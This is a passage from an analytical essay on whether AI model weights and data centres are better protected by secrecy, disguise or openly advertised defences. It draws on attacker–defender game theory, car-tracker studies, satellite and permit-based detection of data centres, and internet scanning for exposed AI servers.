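Powell's attacker strikes once, but many real attackers watch a target, probe it and come back. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, studied a game with several rounds. In each round the defender chooses between short-term protection, such as patrols, and lasting protection, such as walls. She then tells the truth about her choice, says nothing or lies. The attacker hears this and decides whether to attack. If he does,

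**chance of success = attack effort / (attack effort + defence)**

An attack with an effort of 1 against a defence of 2 therefore succeeds one time in three.

In their examples, telling the truth costs the defender least, silence costs more and lying costs most. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggested that, under those conditions, a defender with no private information should always tell the truth. An attacker who knows her situation as well as she does can work out what she will do, so silence would add to her costs without benefiting her. Secrecy or deception can help her only if he is unsure about something, such as how well her defences work, what they cost her or how much the target is worth.

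One of their examples shows how a bluff can benefit the defender. The target is worth 20 to the attacker, and attacking subtracts 8 from his payoff. Patrols provide a defence of 2. A wall provides 1, half of which lasts into the next round. The attacker thinks patrols are probably a small burden on the defender, but they are a large burden on this one, perhaps because her constituents dislike them.

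If she built a wall and said so, an attack would succeed half the time, and the attacker would expect to gain 10, which is more than his cost. Against patrols he would expect only about 6.7, so he would stay away. She therefore builds the wall and claims to have patrols. By the second round he has seen the wall and knows that she lied, but the bluff has given her time to add to it. With half of the first wall still standing, her defence is now 1.5. An attack would succeed 40 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 8, which only covers his cost, so he stays away again.

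An AI company that has moved into a half-finished building could exaggerate its security until the proper locks arrive. It could not do this for long if outsiders could inspect its defences. Zhuang and colleagues found that secrecy or deception lasts for one round at most if the attacker sees each round's defences at the start of the next. They also found cases where the defender lied in both rounds of a two-round game when the attacker never saw the defences.

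A "round" has no fixed length in real life. For a large campus, it might last until someone buys the next satellite image or reads the planning file. Encryption settings and internal rules stay hidden longer, so an owner can be vague about them for years unless an insider talks.

Secrecy in this game also works differently from disguising a valuable server. The stronger or less valuable defender stays silent, at a small cost, to show that she is not worth attacking. A weaker defender may then copy her. In one case, the only equilibrium that Zhuang and colleagues report is one where the weak defender stays silent a third of the time, which leaves the attacker unsure what silence means.

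They also found that equilibria with secrecy or deception were rare compared with how often people use both in practice. They suspect this is partly because game theory assumes fully rational players. A real attacker may well fall for a disguise that a fully rational one would see through, but an owner who relies on this needs the attacker to make a mistake.

### One valuable site among a hundred

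We can use the same formula to compare guarding with pooling. Suppose an owner has 100 identical-looking sites, one of which holds a valuable model. She has a defence budget of 4 and faces one attack with an effort of 1.

If the defender visibly spends her whole budget of 4 on the valuable site, the attacker knows where to go and succeeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the time. If she spreads the budget evenly over all 100 sites, each gets 0.04, and an attack on the valuable site succeeds 1 / 1.04, or 96 percent, of the time. But an attacker who does not know which site is valuable picks it only 1 time in 100, so the overall chance of loss is about 1 percent.

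The table adds two other choices. It assumes that an attacker who does not know which site is valuable picks at random among the sites with the most visible protection.

| How she spends the budget | Chance of loss if he does not know the site | Chance of loss if he knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly, on the valuable site | 20% | 20% |
| Visibly, on the valuable site and nine others | 7% | 71% |
| Evenly, on all 100 sites | 1% | 96% |
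| Invisibly, on the valuable site | 0.2% | 20% |

If *q* is the chance that the attacker knows the site, then spreading the budget evenly across all 100 sites makes the chance of loss *q* × 96% + (1 − *q*) × 1%, which is below 20 percent when *q* is below 20 percent. Guarding ten sites is never the best choice, because it beats guarding one site only when *q* is below 20 percent, and then guarding all 100 is better still.

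The threshold equals the chance that the concentrated defence fails, and it does not depend on the number of sites. If the attacker's effort were 4 instead of 1, the concentrated defence would fail half the time, and spreading would be better for any *q* below 50 percent. Here too, disguise becomes more attractive when guarding is weak, though again a stronger attacker is probably also better at searching.

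Spreading the budget across the sites adds almost no protection. An attacker who did not know the site would succeed 1 percent of the time with no defences anywhere, and 0.96 percent of the time with the whole budget spread out. Nearly all the protection comes from the attacker not knowing the site, so the owner would be about as safe without spending the budget.

The last row of the table is at least as good as every other row in both columns, which supports combining disguise with defences that outsiders cannot see, such as encryption and stronger inner doors. However, the contractors who fit the doors will know which site they worked on.

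All of this assumes a single attack. If the budget is spread across all 100 sites and ten thieves each try a different one, the chance of loss is about 10 percent. Ten independent attacks on the one guarded site would succeed at least once 89 percent of the time. Spreading the budget therefore still looks better after ten attempts. It fails when attackers can easily check all 100 sites, because one of them will then find the valuable one.

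### When publishing the defences is better

Other models support openness. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes one that Bier built with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. A defender divides her resources among several sites without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees the division and picks a target.

Bier concludes that the defender should make her defences public. She can divide them among targets in the same way she would in secret, so she can do at least as well, and she may also steer the attacker towards a less important target.

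Suppose a company has a model worth $1 billion to it but only $100 million to a thief, who would have to sell it secretly. The model is kept in a data centre whose locks would stop 85 percent of attacks. The company also has an unguarded warehouse of spare servers worth $20 million to either the company or a thief. A thief who knows all this expects $15 million from the data centre and $20 million from the warehouse, so he robs the warehouse. A thief who cannot see the locks might guess that they fail half the time, expect $50 million and attack the data centre. The company's expected loss would then be $150 million instead of $20 million.

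This works because the thief already knows which building holds the AI model, so seeing the locks doesn't help him find it. Bier makes the same assumption in her model, but says that secrecy or even deception can help when the attacker is unsure what each site is worth. Such an attacker may try to work out the sites' value by watching which ones the owner protects. The owner of a disguised AI server faces this kind of attacker.

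Bier gives two further exceptions. One applies to defences that the owner cannot divide among all the targets. If an airline has enough air marshals for only a tenth of its flights, it is better to keep secret which flights have one. Similarly, an owner who can afford only four guards for 100 sites can put them in plain clothes and move them around unpredictably. Hausken reports a related result by Bernhardt and Polborn, that a country that values its targets about equally should conceal its defences and distribute them at random.

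The other exception is an attacker who prefers well-defended targets. Some hackers take pride in breaking into the most secure systems, and terrorists may get more publicity from attacking a place like the Pentagon. A leading AI company probably attracts some of these people. They mainly threaten companies that are already famous, which could not hide anyway.

#### Revealing part of the truth

Disclosure can also help a defender who does have private information, if she chooses carefully what to reveal. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a ranger, a poacher and two rhinos.

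Suppose the rhinos graze each day in either two mountain pastures or two lowland ones, with one animal in each pasture, and choose the lowlands 55 percent of the time. The ranger knows where they are from radio tags and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. The poacher gains 2 if he kills a rhino, loses 1 if she catches him and loses 0.5 if he finds no rhino. With no other information, he hunts in the lowlands, where he expects to gain 0.05. The ranger loses 10 whenever he kills a rhino, so her average loss is 2.75 a day.

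Now suppose that on 10 percent of days, all of them lowland days, the ranger announces where the rhinos are. The remaining days divide equally between mountain and lowland, so when the poacher hears nothing, he puts the chance of finding a rhino in the lowlands at 50 percent instead of 55. His expected gain falls to zero, and by assumption he stays at home. He hunts only on the days with an announcement, and the ranger's average loss falls from 2.75 to 0.5.

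The scheme works only if the poacher knows the ranger's rule and believes her, so Rabinovich and colleagues assume that he can check her records afterwards. The rhinos must also move. The owner of a data centre could likewise use the method only for facts that change, such as which of several sites holds an encrypted copy this week.

Rabinovich and colleagues also identified two cases where the defender gains nothing from disclosure. In the first, her only secret is where she has placed her guards. The second is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker can ignore what he hears, so he will use the information only if it helps him and therefore hurts her.

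Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, found a similar dividing line when they studied plain-clothes police. In their example, a small station has one or two patrols, with equal probability, and must protect three districts. It loses 12 from an unopposed attack in either of the first two districts and 2 from one in the third. When the station has two patrols and announces its plans, its best plan is to divide the patrols' time among all three districts, and it loses 1.5 on average.

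If the police instead put one patrol in plain clothes, the attacker sees a single patrol and cannot tell whether there is another. He attacks one of the two valuable districts, but both have a patrol, so the police lose nothing. Guo and colleagues then changed the example so that the police gained 8 from stopping an attack in the third district. The game was no longer zero-sum, and announcing the plans became better than hiding a patrol.

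Two factors explain why these results differ. The first is whether the attacker already knows where the valuable asset is. Visible guards can lead him to it if he doesn't, but if he does, they reveal little and may send him elsewhere. The second is how directly the two sides' interests conflict. A burglar who fails might go to prison, so he and the owner would both prefer no attack to a failed one. An owner at a known address can therefore benefit from advertising strong defences. A state that attacks over a network from its own territory loses little if it fails, so its interests are more nearly opposite to the owner's, and the owner gains more from hidden guards and alarms.

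### Hidden and advertised car trackers

Lojack is an anti-theft radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. After a theft, someone switches it on remotely and the police follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had Lojack, but in Mexico thieves could tell from the car's model.

Ayres and Levitt studied the American version, Lojack, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). They pointed out that visible precautions, such as barbed wire, may move crime to people without them, whereas hidden ones may protect everyone because criminals cannot tell who has them. Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston after the trackers arrived, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary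 of their working paper.

Those falls may have had other causes too. A better measure is Ayres and Levitt's estimate that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. They found no appreciable change in other crimes. Tracker buyers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and other car owners received the rest.

A few hidden trackers can have a large effect because professional thieves steal many cars. If one car in 50 has a tracker, stealing a single car is fairly safe for the thief. But a workshop that strips 100 stolen cars a year for parts has an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, which could lead the police to it. Police in Los Angeles used the trackers to break up 53 of these workshops.

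In 2001, Ford began installing Lojack free of charge in certain models in four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thieves avoided cars they knew were protected, so advertising the protection deterred theft instead of attracting it.

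Some thieves went elsewhere. In states without the service, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 52 percent, or about 22 cars a year, which offset 18 percent of the thefts that the trackers had prevented. The rise was concentrated in the states closest to the programme, where thefts of these models increased by 156 percent. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models. This suggests that many thieves wanted parts for a particular model and looked for the same model elsewhere.

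In *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) used a simple model to explain why the two countries differed. If thieves cannot tell which cars have trackers, they treat all similar-looking cars as equally likely to have one, so all of those cars become less attractive. If thieves can tell, they avoid the protected cars and may steal more of the others.

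Mexico also provided an accidental test of partly hidden protection. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Only 60 percent did, and thieves could not see who had renewed. The trackers reduced theft by 51 percent in the first year, when every car had the service, and by 44 percent in the second. The 40 percent who stopped paying apparently still received most of the benefit, although some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

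Visible guards have had a similar effect. After terrorists attacked the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police around the clock at all the city's Jewish institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found a large drop in car theft where the police stood, which Gonzalez-Navarro puts at 75 percent, and no appreciable change outside that narrow area. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, pointed out that the authorities had moved police from unprotected blocks to protected ones, which makes the comparison less reliable. The finding also concerns car thieves, who had no interest in the institutions, so it does not show whether the police made those buildings more or less attractive to another terrorist.

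### From cars to AI systems

Anyone can see roughly what a parked car is worth. When Ford advertised its trackers, thieves learned that certain cars would be harder to keep after stealing them, but they learned nothing new about the cars' value. The Mexican results therefore support open guarding at AI sites that attackers can already identify. They provide little evidence about guarding a server that looks like office equipment, because a visible guard would reveal that the server is valuable as well as protected.

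Thieves in Mexico who wanted a particular Ford found the same model in a state without trackers. Someone who wants a particular AI model may likewise look for another copy, such as one at a cloud partner or on a researcher's laptop. An owner who fortifies the main data centre should expect more attempts on the weaker copies, and remove or protect them first. Thieves who only want processors to sell can go to a different company.

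Hidden car trackers are harder to adapt to AI systems. They worked partly because the police could recover the car and arrest the thief. Nobody can recover a copied file, and a foreign intelligence service has little fear of arrest. The nearest equivalents are canaries, such as false passwords that set off an alarm. A criminal group that breaks into hundreds of companies might be deterred if a few of those companies had such alarms and shared what they learned with the police. But a state that wants one company's model attacks only that company and its suppliers, so alarms elsewhere would hardly affect it.

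The car studies also suggest that companies will buy too few hidden defences, since most of the benefit may go to others. Bier's model implies that they will buy too many visible ones. When each owner decides alone, a stronger fence is worth building partly because it sends the attacker to a neighbour. The neighbour then builds a stronger fence too, and together they spend more than a single owner of both sites would. This may not describe AI companies today, because IAPS thinks they spend too little on security overall. A cloud company that owns hundreds of sites avoids much of the problem, because if it hides alarms in a few of them, it gets the benefit at all the others.

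## Can an AI system pass for ordinary equipment?

If outsiders can already recognise a site, visible guards reveal little about it. The case against open guarding and the whole case for disguise therefore depend on whether an AI system can pass for something else.

Heat is the main obstacle to disguise, so smaller AI systems are easier to pass off as ordinary equipment. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to leave the building. A gigawatt campus gives off as much heat as a million one-kilowatt heaters and a current AI rack as much as a hundred of them, while a file on an unplugged drive gives off none.

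### How outsiders find a campus

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, ranging from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of *IT power*, the power available to the computers. Epoch put Project Rainier's site in New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts, well above the 751 in the Maryland and Sandia estimate.

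According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a data centre usually starts with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, the New York Times alerted Epoch to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers knew only that some were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

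From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or factory, but it usually has a distinctive combination of equipment outside. Cooling units, mostly rectangular with fans on top, stand around the building or on the roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it tends to look like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside its own building, with cables coming out. Data centres are most commonly confused with warehouses. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, a building of that size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

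Public records also reveal much about a data centre. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air quality permit. Many local governments put these permits online, where anyone looking for AI systems can read them. A permit file may contain the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and even blueprints. Plans for one of the Project Rainier data centres, cited in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, include 238 emergency diesel generators.

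FAS warns that without a lead, analysts may be unable to pick out even very large data centres, because the buildings can be too generic. Satellite images are better for following construction, when a site changes quickly. They can also show what a roof later covers, such as the foundations of a data hall, which may reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst who learns of the site years later can still count the rows.

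Images can also expose false or premature announcements. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and FAS judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

### Estimating a site's power from its fans

Epoch estimates a data centre's size from its cooling equipment. In a satellite image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They had already used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how much heat a unit can remove, based on features such as the number and width of its fans. The model gave the seven towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts each.

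A permit provided a check. It listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

**144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts**

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

The towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, which is more than the computers produce, because power supplies and lighting give off heat too. For a company like Google, Epoch assumes that a site's total power at its peak is 1.2 times its IT power. The cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total power, so the computers in this building could use roughly 175 to 210 megawatts.

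Omaha is one of the method's best results. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. For Omaha, that would be 105 to 421 megawatts. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference value, such as a figure based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, the researchers used those reference values to tune the model, so it may do less well on new sites. Their analysis suggests that 80 percent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

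Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch once applied the cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Epoch therefore combines several sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts for the total power of each building, and Epoch settled on 147.

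An attacker needs much less precision than this, because an estimate wrong by a factor of two is enough to tell a 200-megawatt AI site from a warehouse.

#### Identical buildings with different cooling

Cooling can also distinguish buildings that otherwise look alike. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. In an image from August 2026, one roof in the north zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the roof next to it had no visible cooling. Roofs in the south zone had many more cooling units. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and attributed 286 megawatts of IT power to four buildings in the other two zones.

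Huawei probably wasn't trying to disguise anything, but the campus shows how hard it would be to hide AI buildings among ordinary ones, even though an observer could not have told them apart by their walls alone.

Some images also showed which buildings were running. At least one cooling tower had what looked like water vapour above it, and the fans on several others had left coloured "ghosts", which indicates that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye found signs of operation at three of the four buildings.

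They were much less certain about what was inside, because satellites can't see chips through a roof. They inferred the types and numbers of chips from Huawei's sales and the buildings' power. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Outsiders may know even less about whose models a site runs. AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret. The owner of a leading model can't disguise the campus, but may therefore be able to hide which campus, or which building on it, holds a copy of the weights.

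### Uncatalogued data centres

Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. It gets this figure by comparing the computing power at the sites in the database with a worldwide total based on chip sales.

Epoch has not catalogued the other 54 percent, but it isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Some sites may be missing because no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and others because Epoch has not looked for them yet.

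Ownership figures support this. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their share is still about the same, they own at least 25 of the 54 percentage points missing from the database, even if every site in it belongs to one of them. Those chips belong to well-known companies, but outsiders haven't matched them to buildings.

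In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on how inspectors might enforce an international agreement on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) come closer to estimating how much could be hidden. Using Epoch's data, they report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. However, an unknown owner may only be a small company that nobody has written about.

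Some press coverage has confused the data centers Epoch AI has mapped with those it hasn't. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch's announcement of its database, put the 13 US sites it then tracked at about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, describes that 15 percent as a "hidden subset" of facilities too obscure to find, when it was the share Epoch had found. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* has "hidden" in its headline but reports the figure correctly.

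By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put coverage at 44 percent, across 86 sites. The database's share of a growing total had nearly tripled in under a year. Many of the sites missing earlier were evidently not hard to find once someone looked for them.

### Amazon's plainer buildings

Amazon's standard data centre is a partial exception. It has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch's cooling model does not cover these buildings because their cooling systems are hard to analyse from above.

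This makes the buildings harder to measure, but not necessarily harder to find. Epoch identified Amazon's Mississippi site from its resemblance to one in Indiana, and a satellite image of the Mississippi site in the FAS study shows rows of backup generators. When a company builds the same plain design many times, an analyst who has confirmed one example can look for others.

Epoch expects the design to become less viable as AI equipment packs more power into the same space. Air carries heat away less effectively than liquid, so denser equipment needs larger cooling systems, which must release hot air or water vapour outdoors. If Epoch is right, large AI sites will become easier to recognise.

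### Heat and exhaust from space

Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight. They show that a site has chillers, but usually not whether the chillers are running. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, and they also work at night.

Until recently, publicly available thermal images were too coarse to show single machines. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), the head of the British company SatVu said that SatVu's cameras are 30 times more powerful than those of NASA's Landsat satellites and the European Copernicus programme. "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building," he said. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite launched on 30 March 2026 and became fully operational on 29 June, according to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*.

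SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres on the ground. The company, which sells such images and so has an interest in presenting them well, says the image showed which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. The data centre belonged to a bitcoin mining company. Mining and AI both turn electricity into heat, so an observer could not necessarily tell from the image which of the two a building was used for.

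The satellite detects warm surfaces, and analysts infer what is happening inside. It does not see through walls, despite The National's headline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. An office that empties at six would presumably cool down overnight. According to the same report, analysts probably cannot use satellite images to tell AI data centres from other kinds, and may have trouble even telling data centres from other industrial buildings.

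#### The exhaust from Colossus 2

A data centre that generates its own electricity may also produce detectable exhaust. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which gets power from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The company had 69 turbines there by August 2026, and in late July only 14 of them had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides.

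Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, which is too large to show a building. The researchers therefore collected two weeks of images at a time, rotated each one so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them. They also subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. A plume appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 the emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, give or take 165, which is about 19 times what they calculated from the permit for the 41 permanent turbines the company plans to install.

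Gauld and colleagues say the method would have missed a plant emitting at the permitted level, about 47 kilograms an hour. They also knew where the turbines were before they began. Their result is therefore better evidence that satellites can check a known site than that they can discover a secret one.

People living near a data centre may investigate it for their own reasons. At the earlier Colossus site in Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines. FAS recounts that a commissioned flight over the site in spring 2025 photographed 35, and that the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. The residents were worried about air pollution, but photographs like theirs also show an attacker where the power equipment is. A large project has many observers, including thousands of construction workers.

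### Below ten megawatts

Smaller sites are much harder to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 processors. A small data centre can fit inside an existing office or industrial building, where it may have none of the features that analysts look for at a large campus. An observer would also have to check more buildings.

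At the same ratio of about one kilowatt per processor, the small data centre in the earlier example, with 3,200 processors, would use about 3.2 megawatts, well below the limit. Disguising it as an office would still be implausible, because 3.2 megawatts is roughly what 3,200 American homes use on average. The electricity company would have to supply that power, and the building would have to get rid of the heat.

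Small sites leave other traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents, aerial and infrared images, news reports and social media posts among the sources that could reveal an undeclared data centre. These clues become scarcer as the site shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a smaller facility employs fewer people and attracts less public attention. They therefore expect that, as AI needs less computing power, detecting hidden sites will be the first part of an international agreement to fail.

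Their analysis is about governments trying to find every site above a certain size. A thief has an easier task, needing to find only one, but can't demand electricity records or send inspectors as a government can. A site of a few megawatts can probably pass for an ordinary small data centre, and people who aren't looking for it may not notice it, but its electricity supplier will.

### One rack in a server room

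A current AI rack is about the size of a tall cupboard. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 holds 72 processors, is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. According to Epoch's explainer, it uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a non-AI data centre.

The table compares systems of different sizes with that ordinary rack. The figures in the first, second and fourth rows are rough because they assume one kilowatt per processor.

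| System | Power | Equivalent in ordinary racks |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100 processors | 8 kW | 0.8 |
| Cabinet of four such servers | 32 kW | 3 |
| NVL72 rack | over 100 kW | over 10 |
| Small data centre with 3,200 processors | 3.2 MW | 320 |
| New Carlisle campus | 1,037 MW | 104,000 |

Suppose a company has a server room with ten ordinary racks, and enough electricity and cooling for the 100 kilowatts they use. Adding one NVL72 would double the heat. If the room is 40 square metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling, it contains about 120 kilograms of air, and the extra 100 kilowatts would warm that air by 25°C in about 30 seconds. The walls and equipment would absorb some heat and slow this down, but the machines would soon have to shut down.

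A stronger air conditioner would not be a good solution either. To carry away 100 kilowatts while warming by 15°C, about 5,500 litres of air have to flow past the chips every second, compared with 1.6 litres of water. Modern AI racks therefore run liquid through metal plates on the processors. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to cooling equipment outdoors.

A normal server room can't support a current AI rack without a larger power supply, liquid cooling and somewhere to release the heat. The electricians and plumbers who do this work might wonder why a small office needs it. But from the street or from above, equipment that removes 100 kilowatts of heat might look like the air conditioning of any commercial building. In a thermal image with 3.5-metre pixels, it might appear as one or two warm dots.

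The electricity meter gives a clearer signal. Suppose the office used 40 kilowatts during the day and 10 at night before the rack arrived. If the rack runs constantly, the office now uses 140 and 110, which is 3.5 times as much during the day and 11 times as much at night. Over a year the rack uses about 876,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $114,000 at 13 cents each. Anyone who sees the bills will notice the increase, although the bills alone do not show that the load is AI.

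Disguising a whole AI rack as office equipment is therefore unlikely to fool anyone who works in the building or supplies it, but it might fool a burglar who spends a few minutes inside and doesn't notice the pipes.

### A single machine or a file

A single server is much easier to overlook. A machine with eight H100 processors uses about 8 kilowatts, a little less than an ordinary full rack, so a server room with spare capacity can probably power and cool it without new equipment. In a plain casing, it looks like any other server to someone who does not open it or measure its power use. One or a few such machines can hold a complete large model in memory, so this is the smallest form in which a leading model can run and still look ordinary.

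The disguise is more convincing in a room already full of hot, noisy machines than in an ordinary office. A small office file server typically uses a few hundred watts. An AI server in its place would give off as much heat as five portable heaters at full power, and its fans would be loud. People working nearby would notice the difference when it was running, even if they did not know what it was.

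A weights file can look ordinary. It has no shape or temperature of its own, and encryption hides its contents. A terabyte is an ordinary amount for a company to store, so the file could just as well be a backup or a video archive. Someone who finds a drive holding the file learns only that it contains something encrypted.

A stored model has to be run before it can answer questions, however, and a running copy is only as easy to hide as the machines it runs on. A research team might need a single server, but a service with millions of users needs thousands of processors. Disguise therefore suits a spare copy much better than the copies that earn money.

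### A machine on the internet

A server that looks ordinary in its rack may still be recognisable over a network. Every device that accepts connections from the internet has an address, and IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion. A scanning program sends a short message to each address and records which ones respond.

In 2013 the computer scientists Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman introduced ZMap, a free program that could scan the whole IPv4 internet from one computer in under 45 minutes, or about 1.5 million addresses a second. Companies such as Shodan and Censys now scan continuously and let customers search the results, so an attacker doesn't need to run a scan.

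Once a server answers, the scanner can try to identify its software. Many programs send their name and version to anyone who connects. Unless the owner has restricted access, some programs that run AI models will also list the models they hold, so a remote stranger can learn more from one message than a burglar could by looking at the machine.

#### Unusual ports

Each address has 65,536 numbered *ports*, which let one machine offer several services. By convention, websites use port 80, or port 443 for encrypted connections. A quick scan tries only one port at each address, so it misses services on other ports.

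Services on unusual ports are very common. In a 2021 study called LZR, Liz Izhikevich, Renata Teixeira and Durumeric found that only 3 percent of services using HTTP, the basic web protocol, were on its usual port, 80. Only 6 percent of those using TLS, the standard form of encryption, were on its usual port, 443. An unusual port is therefore not suspicious in itself, but scanners have good reason to check more than the usual ports.

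One computer running at ZMap's speed would need more than five years to try every port at every IPv4 address, and a hundred would need about three weeks. But at the same speed, one computer could try every port at a company with 256 addresses in about 11 seconds. An unusual port may therefore keep a server out of a quick survey of the whole internet, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who has already chosen the company as a target.

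#### How soon strangers arrive

Attackers soon find a new server on the internet. In 2021 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put 320 honeypots online. These decoy servers offered common services such as remote login and databases, and were deliberately easy to break into. Attackers compromised 80 percent of them within 24 hours and all of them within a week.

Those figures measure break-ins, so scanners must have found the machines even sooner. A well-protected server would have survived longer, but attackers would still have found it.

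#### Exposed AI servers

Many owners of AI servers have left them open to strangers, probably by accident in most cases. Two surveys looked for Ollama, a free program for running AI models on your own machine. By default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so an owner has to change a setting to expose it.

In September 2025, Cisco's security research team, Talos, reported finding more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers through Shodan. About a fifth of them had models ready to answer anyone who connected. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries.

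The second number is about 160 times the first, but the surveys counted differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much exposure grew in those four months. Talos made a quick search of one database, while SentinelOne and Censys counted every machine that appeared during 293 days of scanning, including some that were online only briefly. Most of the machines ran models that anyone can download for free, so their owners were exposing computing power more than secret weights. Even so, the surveys show that outsiders can find very large numbers of AI servers without knowing anything about the buildings they are in.

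An internet scan finds only machines that respond to it, so it misses a server that accepts no connections from the internet. A model that customers use has to be reachable, but the machine that receives their requests is usually separate from the ones that hold the weights. An attacker who breaks into that exposed machine can use it to scan the company's internal network, where servers often accept more types of connection.

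## Does disguise survive insiders and states?

The people who installed an AI system can recognise it without the satellite images, permits or network scans that strangers need, and they can tell others where it is. States are especially good at recruiting such people, and also have the resources to search for years.

### One informed person is enough

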